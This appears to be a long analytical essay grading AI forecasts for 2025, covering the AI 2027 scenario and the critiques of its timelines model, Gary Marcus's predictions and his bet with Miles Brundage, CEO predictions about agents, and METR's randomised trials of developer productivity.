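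Several readers thought these grades were generous. One asked how the authors could grade the size of a lead without naming the company that held it. The same reader had expected OpenBrain to keep its best model private for months, but real companies seemed to release theirs within about a month. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. Another reader objected that the authors had counted biological weapons as "on track" because two companies had raised their risk levels, although Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

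A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can grade claims about whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intended, until something goes wrong. This is a serious problem for the whole scenario, because its two endings depend on the AIs' actual goals, and the 2025 predictions about those goals could hardly have been proved wrong.

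### From a pace to a date

In the scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and then improves itself until it is superintelligent by the end of the year. This period, which the authors call the takeoff, runs from 21 to 33 months after April 2025. To adjust the timeline, they divide both figures by the pace. At a pace of 0.65, the figures become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029.

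The choice of average makes a large difference here:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The authors then moved their dates later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. Lifland told Filan that neither investment in chips nor hiring at AI companies can keep rising at recent rates for more than a few years. To calculate the effect, the authors tuned their newer model until it gave the stretched dates without any slowdown in this growth, then added the slowdown. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design, which would shorten the takeoff.

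Stretching the timeline this way magnifies small errors. Suppose reality covered six months of the story in nine months, a pace of 0.67. If it actually covered seven, the projected takeoff would begin four or five months earlier and end about seven months earlier. Some of the 2025 measurements are easily uncertain enough to produce that one-month error.

It also assumes that the delay keeps growing, but one year of data can't show whether the delay is growing or fixed. If progress was late by a fixed amount, as Kokotajlo's argument about the research multiplier suggests, a delay of nine months in 2025 would still be nine months in 2027. The takeoff would run from about October 2027 to about October 2028, ending eight months earlier than at a pace of 0.65.

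The largest assumption is that the same multiplier applies to the takeoff itself. AI 2027 bases 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends, but in 2027 AI-assisted research makes AI better at research, and AI 2027 says this could easily go up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario. Lifland expects the two periods to be related because reaching full coding automation soon would suggest that capability takes less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, so the remaining steps should be quicker too. This is a sensible argument for some correlation, but it doesn't justify using exactly the same multiplier for both periods.

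### The critics of the timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion forecast meant to explain why 2027 was plausible, drew more technical criticism than the scenario did. It tried to predict when the first superhuman coder would arrive, defined as an AI that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for each human engineer.

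One of the two methods extends METR's time horizons, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that growth would slow down. His median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks.

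The time needed from March 2025 can be calculated by assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. This calculation leaves out the method's other adjustments, such as the one for AI speeding up research.

| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 103 months | 41 months |
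| Infinite | never | 45 months |

In the right-hand column, making the task a hundred times longer adds only four months. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and however many there are, they never total more than 45 months. Under that assumption, AI can do tasks of any length by the end of 2028, and how good a coder has to be hardly affects the forecast date.

The 2025 results do little to show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. After nine months, the curve with a constant doubling time has doubled 2.0 times and the accelerating one 2.1 times, a difference of about 9% in the time horizon. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval spans a factor of four.

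This curve was the main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a long article by a computational physicist. Lifland had by then revised the model in response to earlier feedback, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic reply, said that its author had also found the curve suspicious and had set its probability to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* was less favorable to titotal, arguing that much of the dispute was about how closely a model has to match past data and that titotal was sometimes too strict.

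Lifland replied that this was still the "least bad" model available, and that publishing it had let people like titotal find its faults. In titotal's view, people shouldn't base decisions on a model unless it has either a strong theoretical justification or a good record on existing data. Another critic said a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's.

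Lifland was right about the benefit of publishing, but the corrections show how easily the original dates could shift. His May 2025 revision moved the time horizon method's median from 2027 to 2029. In December the authors reported a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on research. In one example, the research multiplier should have been 1.87 halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code gave 3.06. The bug had made the model's median about nine months too early.

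The criticism weakened the story less than the model, because the story's 2027 date didn't come from the model. Lifland told Filan that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo then thought that AI models mainly lacked the ability to stay on course during long tasks, and that much more training aimed at this might be enough. The team changed few of the story's dates after building the model, partly because doing so would have required so much rewriting.

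Lifland has since become more confident in superexponential growth, and gave it about 90% in the interview. He argues that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. He also thinks somebody who can manage a 100-year project needs few new skills to manage a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires many.

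That is a good argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards, if AI ever gets that far, but it doesn't establish when. Filan asked why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 and not, say, 2053, and Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had set the rate of acceleration mostly from his own sense of how hard different jumps are. He said one sign to watch for is models' success rates falling less steeply as tasks get longer, but that this may not be happening yet.

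### The 2026 grades

The forecast update for the second quarter of 2026 graded the scenario again and put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. By then, AI company revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and valuations had roughly caught up with it. But the update also dropped some predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the worst misses, so leaving it out probably accounts for part of the apparent improvement.

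They thought the story's early 2026 section, which is about coding automation, was very accurate, and the mid-2026 section less so. They saw no sign that China's government had begun merging the country's AI companies and giving them most of its new chips, as happens in the story. They were roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind, since Epoch's index suggested about four. Their largest error was expecting many more people to name AI as an important problem than did.

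They calculated that AI would be able to take over coding in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. They had also stopped relying mainly on time horizons, partly because people disagreed so widely about superexponential growth. They now gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, which is more clearly linked to automating their work but much harder to measure.

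## Gary Marcus's 25 predictions and other yearly lists

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025 at the turn of the year. Most were that something would not happen or would not change. A year later, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, a much higher score than the AI 2027 team gave its own forecasts.

### Marcus's argument

When he published the list, Marcus wrote that AI would presumably overcome all its weak spots someday, but that current techniques weren't adequate. He doesn't claim that AI has stopped improving or that machines can never reason. He has described AI's weak spots since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*: neural networks get facts wrong, reason badly, and struggle to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts. Since 1998 he has also written about distribution shift, where a network does well on examples like those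 in its training data and badly on others.

If that is the underlying problem, bigger models and more data will cover more cases without fixing it, and each increase in scale should help less than the one before. Since 2022, Marcus has described scaling laws as generalizations that will hold only for a time. Amodei similarly calls them "empirical regularities", and the two men disagree mainly about when they will stop holding. Marcus favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules and symbols.

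By the end of 2025, Marcus thought many people would agree with him about diminishing returns from scaling. GPT-5 had been underwhelming and still made things up. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) noted that imminent AGI had gone out of fashion and that people as different as Marcus and Sutskever were declaring scaling dead.

Despite the mood, Epoch's capabilities index rose faster in 2025 than it had before April 2024. Marcus can fairly reply that his claim was about pure scaling, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. But he could be right about scaling while the models kept improving quickly, so his argument gave little help in predicting how good they would be by December.

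### The list and his score

Marcus had high confidence in 17 of the predictions, medium confidence in six and low confidence in two. Many of the high-confidence ones were about the technology. He predicted that there would be no AGI, despite what Elon Musk had said, and that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would persist. He also predicted that companies would hype agents that were unreliable outside narrow uses, and that no humanoid robot would come close to Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*.

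Others were about business and government. Profits from AI models would be modest or nonexistent, AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce (and probably less than 5%), and few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to it. Driverless cars would operate in only a modest number of cities. The United States would have very little regulation of generative AI, and copyright lawsuits would continue. In the seventeenth item, Marcus reaffirmed three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3, so the total is 17 only if those three count as one.

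Marcus didn't say which prediction had failed. This is only a guess, but it may have been the one on regulation, which added that much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of a yearly review of the field, notes that the European Commission was phasing in the duties under its AI Act and relying on a voluntary code first.

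He also left the other eight predictions out of his score. They did much worse.

| Prediction | Confidence | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company gets a lasting technical lead; American, Chinese and some European models converge | Medium | DeepSeek came close to o1 in January, and the leading American company was at most about two months ahead | Mostly right, but doubtful on Europe |
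| Few companies and even fewer consumers adopt o3 widely, because of its price and reliability | Medium | GPT-5 followed o3 after less than four months | Unclear |
| Companies experiment, but use AI in production only tentatively | Medium | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from $6.4B to $30.4B | Unclear, leaning wrong |
| Valuations of major AI companies may start to fall | Medium | OpenAI's rose from over $150B to $500B | Wrong |
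| Sora, OpenAI's video model, still has trouble with physics | Medium | Any visible error would satisfy the wording | Almost certainly right |
| Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Medium | Marcus himself wrote only that it was "starting to rise" | Partly right at most |
| A large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part | Low | Depends on what counts as large | Arguable |
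| No "GPT-5 level" model | Low | GPT-5 disappointed many people | Right by his definition |

Marcus's clearest miss was his hedged forecast that 2025 "could well be" the year valuations started to fall. In his review he called 2025 the year of the peak bubble and added that valuations might go up before they fell, a forecast that no rise could contradict. *our bet on whether the ai market will crash* contains a similar forecast that can be settled. One of the two bettors staked $5,000 against $25,000 that a crash, under an agreed definition, would come by the end of 2026. Those odds imply a chance of about one in six.

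The o3 prediction is hard to grade because the version OpenAI released in April was not the expensive one tested in December. The prediction also includes a reason for low adoption. Even a count of o3's users wouldn't show whether other people didn't use it because of its price, because they distrusted it, or because GPT-5 was coming.

Marcus didn't specify how large a cyberattack had to be, or how big a part AI had to play in it, for his prediction to count as correct. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. People could reasonably disagree about whether that was "large-scale".

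Marcus defined a "GPT-5 level" model as a huge leap in every area, as judged by community consensus. GPT-5 didn't meet that standard. He also suggested, with low confidence, that 2025 might instead bring models like o1, which would be good at tasks with plenty of high-quality synthetic training data and only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. He probably underestimated the gains elsewhere, but he was right about where progress would be fastest, which made this prediction more useful than most of the high-confidence ones.

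### Turning each prediction around

Marcus had claimed an even better record for 2024. He thought all seven of his main predictions for that year were essentially correct, with a possible exception because of o3. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, to check them. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two fitted events better.

Marcus had predicted 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level, so the inverse was fewer than 7 or more than 10. Habryka counted more than 20, based on the computing power used to train them, and gave Marcus 0.35 of a point. He gave no points for "modest lasting corporate adoption", because he thought companies were adopting AI about as fast as they had ever adopted anything. He gave full marks for price wars and for the lack of a robust solution to hallucinations. The total was 3.25 out of 7, though Habryka allowed that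 someone could reasonably argue for 4 or perhaps 5.

One reader sided with Marcus on almost every point. The reader argued that GPT-5 had not appeared in 2024, that the benefits of scale seemed to have slowed after GPT-4, and that many companies were trying AI but it was far from clear they would keep using it. Marcus also replied, calling the review uncharitable. He said that only about two GPT-4-level models existed when he predicted 7 to 10, and that he had taken a risk by doubting GPT-5 when almost everyone thought it was imminent.

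Marcus predicted "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". He deserves credit for the part about GPT-5, which didn't come out before 2025, although a prediction market in January 2024 gave a 76% chance that it would. Whether the rest was right depends on whether o1 and o3 count as a massive advance. Habryka thought that reasoning models did, but the prediction's wording doesn't settle the question.

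Most of the high-confidence predictions for 2025 pass Habryka's test easily. For example, "copyright lawsuits will continue" fits the year much better than its opposite. Marcus also worded some of them more carefully than in 2024. Habryka had counted Nvidia's enormous profits against the 2024 list, but the 2025 version excludes chip makers. Anthropic's later share filing showed heavy losses.

However, hardly anyone had predicted that the lawsuits would stop. Comparing a prediction with what other people expected is more useful than inverting it. Another reader made this point by rewriting Marcus's list as an optimist might have put it, saying that AI agents could work reliably in certain uses, driverless cars would operate in several cities, and AI could replace up to 5% of the workforce. The same events would make both lists correct. Losing 5% of jobs to AI in one year would be an economic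 shock, yet Marcus could have counted his prediction as correct.

### How much the outcome should change anyone's mind

The likelihood ratio, used earlier to compare two trends in time horizons, measures what the inversion test misses. It gives the amount by which an outcome should shift the odds between two views:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Marcus didn't attach numerical probabilities to his predictions, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a sceptic gave 99% to "no AGI in 2025" and a believer in fast progress gave it 98%. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.01, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now put the sceptic's at 50.3%. Real believers in fast progress could easily have given 98%, since even the AI 2027 story doesn't depict anything like AGI in 2025.

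The same prediction was a much harder test of Musk's view, because he had thought AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human by about the end of the year. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he challenged this on X and that an investor offered to raise the bet to $10 million. If "probably" meant 60%, Musk gave the actual outcome a 40% chance, and a sceptic who was nearly certain of it gave it about 2.5 times that probability.

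Musk wasn't alone in his optimism. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, lists a programmer who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Most of the 2025 predictions on Taylor's list were too optimistic about AI. Taylor points out that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect rapid progress, so they don't represent everyone who expects it. Marcus did well against these people, but that shows little about how he would have done against more cautious optimists.

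One prediction on Marcus's list, that the valuations of major AI companies would start to fall in 2025, did separate sceptics from believers, but it didn't come true. Suppose a sceptic had given it a 50% chance and a believer 10%. The sceptic would then have given the actual outcome a 50% chance and the believer 90%, a ratio of 1.8 in the believer's favor.

It would take about 58 correct predictions like "no AGI in 2025" to cancel that out, if they were independent and each had a ratio of 1.01. If the probabilities of a fall were 30% and 15% instead, it would still take about 19. But Marcus's high-confidence predictions weren't independent. Unreliable models are also likely to hallucinate, make reasoning errors and be untrustworthy as agents, so several of his 16 successes amount to little more than one.

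This is a little unfair to Marcus, because valuations depend on investors' expectations as well as on how good the models are. He had already admitted being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024. His prediction about valuations is also only one of his medium-confidence predictions. But the calculation shows why 16 out of 17 isn't strong evidence that AI is progressing slowly. Someone who expected fast progress and gave each of the 17 predictions a 95% chance would have expected about 16 to come true.

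### The bet with Miles Brundage

One of Marcus's high-confidence predictions was that no single system would solve more than four of ten tasks by the end of 2025. The tasks come from a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Taylor thinks AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the ten, and marks the prediction correct.

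Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on these tasks:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
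5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
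10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and chooses a charity to receive $2,000 from Marcus. If AI can do fewer, Marcus chooses a charity to receive $20,000 from Brundage. At those stakes, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to break even. But both men promised to donate their own amounts whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charities. They also asked readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds, which they had set to match Brundage's.

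A panel of judges that both men accept will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. For the proofs, the two men later proposed a test with 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which AI would have to get right.

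Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. So even if AI manages everything else, it must also write a Pulitzer-quality book, write an Oscar-quality screenplay or make a Nobel-quality discovery. This probably explains much of the gap between his confidence and the forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. In January 2025, 54 forecasters there gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, although the site's forecast that AI would pass the novel-reading task before 2030 was 99%.

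Marcus's prediction for 2025 was much easier to get right than the bet is to win, because someone could be sure that AI would do eight of the tasks within three years and still doubt that one system would do five of them in the first year.

As of October 2026, the bet has almost fifteen months left, and the coding task looks much closer than it did. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI systems completing software projects that would take people months or years, including a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Tests can show whether a compiler works, but the bet's task starts from a non-expert's description, which is vaguer. The code must also be "bug-free", which human programmers rarely achieve over 10,000 lines.

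The video game task may also be harder than it sounds, since the bet requires AI to learn almost any new game within hours. For a single game, Pokémon or one of similar difficulty, *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave about an 80% chance that AI would play as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year.

The scientific discovery seems the most likely of the three prize-level tasks, because other scientists can test a result. The State of AI Report had predicted that AI agents would make a meaningful discovery, from hypothesis to paper, by autumn 2026. It graded this partly right because discoveries were reported from several systems but people disagreed about their significance. The judges could face a similar disagreement while applying a much higher standard.

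### The State of AI Report

Each autumn, the State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the predictions made in autumn 2024, which cover most of 2025, five were correct, two partly correct and three wrong. Of the next set, for the year to autumn 2026, two were correct, five partly correct and three wrong. According to State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions since 2018 were correct, or 48%. Counting each partly correct prediction as half raises that to 57%.

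That is far below Marcus's 94%, but these predictions were mostly about unusual events. According to the report's own guide to its grades, predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but be uninformative. The hits for 2025 included predictions that an open-source rival would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests, which DeepSeek-R1 did, and that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper written by an AI system. One of the misses was that investment in humanoid robots would fall. It rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

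When the 2026 predictions came out, a commentator asked the language model GPT-5 Pro for a probability on each. The answers, a rough measure of difficulty, implied that about three of the ten would come true, so two full hits and five partial hits is a respectable result. The same exercise on Marcus's high-confidence list would probably have implied a score close to the one he got.

The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions. Its lead author, Benaich (2026), says in *State of AI Report 2026* that he has invested in AI companies since 2013, which gives him a financial interest in how the field looks. The report gives a reason for every grade, so readers can disagree. Some of the hits look generous. In 2023 the report predicted that a large AI company would acquire a company making chips for running models. The 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds" and then counted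 it as a hit, partly because the big cloud companies were designing their own chips. The rewording is inconsistent with the report's stated policy of never editing a prediction's original wording.

They also sometimes graded themselves too harshly. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They think their misses have more often been wrong about timing than about direction, but grading predictions after one year doesn't distinguish the two.

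### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, avoids the one-year deadline. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He gave some events a "no earlier than" date and some a "by" date, and marked others "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

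*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that Brooks's predictions held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. Many readers had thought them very pessimistic in 2018. Brooks leaves the original text and dates unchanged, adds comments beside them, and colours each date that has passed to show whether the prediction was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He has since added a category for technology that seems to meet a prediction but relies on people behind the scenes, such as a driverless taxi that calls a human for help.

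The "no earlier than" predictions have a similar weakness to Marcus's list, because they remain correct if the event never happens. Brooks gave 2021 as the earliest date for a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars, and nothing that happens after 2021 can make that wrong. Such predictions are more informative when the event comes soon after the date. Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that somebody had already written its key paper. Large language models fit this very well, since the paper behind them came out in 2017 and they broke through with the public around 2023. Brooks admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models.

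His scorecard is less informative about 2025 in particular. None of his self-driving predictions has a date in 2025 or 2026, and the dates in his tables are becoming sparse. In March 2025 he added five predictions for the decade to 2036, in which he forecasts whether something will happen, but not when. One is that the hands of humanoid robots will "remain pathetic" compared with human hands. He doesn't say how he would measure this, and he expects to grade the prediction himself.

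## Predictions that AI agents would do useful work in 2025

Brooks grades his own predictions every January. The heads of AI companies also made dated predictions for 2025, the boldest of them about agents, but didn't define what would count as success.

### Altman: agents in the workforce

Sam Altman wrote in his blog post "Reflections", dated 6 January 2025, that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce' and materially ...".

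The word "may" made his prediction almost impossible to disprove. Without it, the first half would have required only that some agents do regular paid work, and coding agents clearly did. In September 2025, Anthropic said that its agent Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million in annualized revenue and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. AI Futures Project quotes this statement in its grading.

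The second half of the prediction is much harder to satisfy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events to compare 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% on average, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, but the rate at which firms completed planned tasks and features showed no statistically significant change.

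The newsletter rkto reports that in a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, roughly 90% of firms had seen no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity in three years. Agents were not yet much use for most of that period, and executives' impressions are a weak measure of productivity. Still, these two studies offer little evidence that agents materially changed what the typical company produced in 2025.

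Altman's less famous post of February 2025 was a better forecast. He wrote that people would mostly spend their time in 2025 as they had in 2024. He expected a coding agent eventually, but one that would need a lot of human supervision and be "surprisingly bad" at some things. In June he wrote that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work".

### Amodei: 90% of the code

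At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

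He didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant all code, the prediction almost certainly failed by a wide margin. By March 2026, 95% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample had introduced coding agents, but agents accounted for only 10.8% of requests to merge new code. METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits (saved changes to a program) on GitHub at about 4% in February.

Both figures understate AI's share, because programmers also submit AI-written code under their own names. If the total amount of code rose by 30% and AI wrote 90% of it, people must have been writing only 13% as much code as before. Some programmers may have reached that point, but it is hard to believe that the average one had by September 2025.

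Amodei may instead have been thinking of Anthropic, since he introduced the claim with "what we are finding". Only Anthropic, which sells the tool in question, has the records to check whether the claim was true there. Any share of code written by AI that it reports depends on whether it counts lines, commits or finished changes, and on whether it credits the AI or the engineer when an engineer rewrites an AI's draft.

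Even if AI did write 90% of code, that share would be a poor measure of productivity. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who reported a 50% productivity boost, according to O'Reilly. That estimate is compatible with AI writing nearly all the code. If writing code takes up 37% of an engineer's time and AI does nine-tenths of it without supervision, the engineer's work takes a third less time, which is a 50% rise in output.

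Amodei had allowed for this, saying that programmers would still have to decide what to build, how it should fit with other code and whether the design was secure. While that lasted, he said, AI would make them more productive. People who repeated the 90% figure often left out this qualification. It has proved more accurate than the figure, at least on employment, where Chen and Stratton couldn't link AI to significant changes at the firms they studied.

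### Zuckerberg: a mid-level engineer

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. He added that it would be very expensive to run at first.

Outsiders can't test what Meta had internally, but his prediction also covered other companies, so the best public models are a reasonable check. If he meant an AI that could write code as well as a mid-level engineer on tasks someone else had defined, he was arguably right by the end of the year, judging by the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a flawed benchmark.

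If he meant an agent that could fill an engineer's post, he was wrong. A useful standard is the agent described in Altman's February post, which can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. Even Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of only about five hours.

By the end of April, Zuckerberg was predicting that AI would write most of the code within 12 to 18 months. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) accused him of moving the goalposts. The new deadline was later, running to October 2026. But his earlier prediction was about what an AI could do, while this one was about how much of the work it would actually do, which normally takes longer to change.

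### Agents outside programming

The best-known case that the predictions failed is *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* by the computer scientist Cal Newport. He grants that coding agents had become impressive but complains that nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of work. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had promised that ChatGPT would do things like fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce had announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. As an example of how agents fell short, Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

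One bad session doesn't show how often agents fail, and the best OSWorld score had nearly tripled during the year, to 72.6%. But OSWorld's tasks are short. If an office job consists of five such tasks and an agent has a 72.6% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole job 20% of the time. The 20% estimate is too low because real agents can sometimes notice and fix a mistake, but a person still has to check the result, and checking a hotel booking takes nearly as long as making one.

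Mistakes are easier to handle in programming, because tests catch many of them and a bad change is simple to undo. A reader of Newport's post suggested that coding also has more structure than, say, negotiating over a house, and that employers will pay well for a tool that could make expensive staff more productive.

Newport is right about most office work in 2025. His broader statement that "none of that ended up happening" goes too far, because programming agents had a large and growing number of paying users by the autumn. The number of users doesn't show whether they were getting more done, which METR had tried to measure.

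### METR's trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised controlled trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

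Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. Developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, with AI allowed on 136 and forbidden on 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available. Nearly all the developers had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor, so METR gave them some training.

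The measure was the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

METR also gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the result. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|
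| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |

AI made the developers an estimated 19% slower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own estimates, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

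Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI, the AI's unreliability, the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. The study's 246 tasks were too few to show how much each one contributed.

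Becker and colleagues acknowledged that several of these conditions are unusual. They thought AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could speed up even these developers. They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the projects required.

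### Why impressions were wrong

The developers were generally good at estimating how long each task would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and still did after months of using it.

METR (2025) thought that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more reliable lesson than "AI slows down developers", which it suspected might not be true. The confidence interval supports that ranking. At the low end of the interval, AI would have slowed developers by only 2%, but they would still have misjudged its effect by 22 percentage points, because they thought it had saved them 20% of their time.

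Developers could easily make this mistake because they do each task only once and never see how long it would have taken the other way. Code appearing quickly is also more memorable than ten minutes spent correcting it, which feels like ordinary work. Some developers said that using AI took less effort, which is a real benefit but easy to confuse with speed.

This is a serious problem for forecasting, because much of the evidence about AI's usefulness consists of people's impressions. Anthropic's technical staff, for instance, later gave a median estimate that AI had doubled their coding productivity. The experts in the trial hadn't used the tools on these projects, and their forecasts were even further off than the developers'. The experts presumably relied on benchmark scores and on earlier experiments, several of which had found large gains on artificial tasks. One of those experiments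 had asked programmers to write a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the language models' training data.

Sixteen developers working on mature projects are too narrow a sample to show that self-reports are always 40 points too high. Correcting every favorable survey by that amount would also be guesswork.

### The follow-up, and why it was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, and METR now paid $50 an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks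 took the new recruits 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

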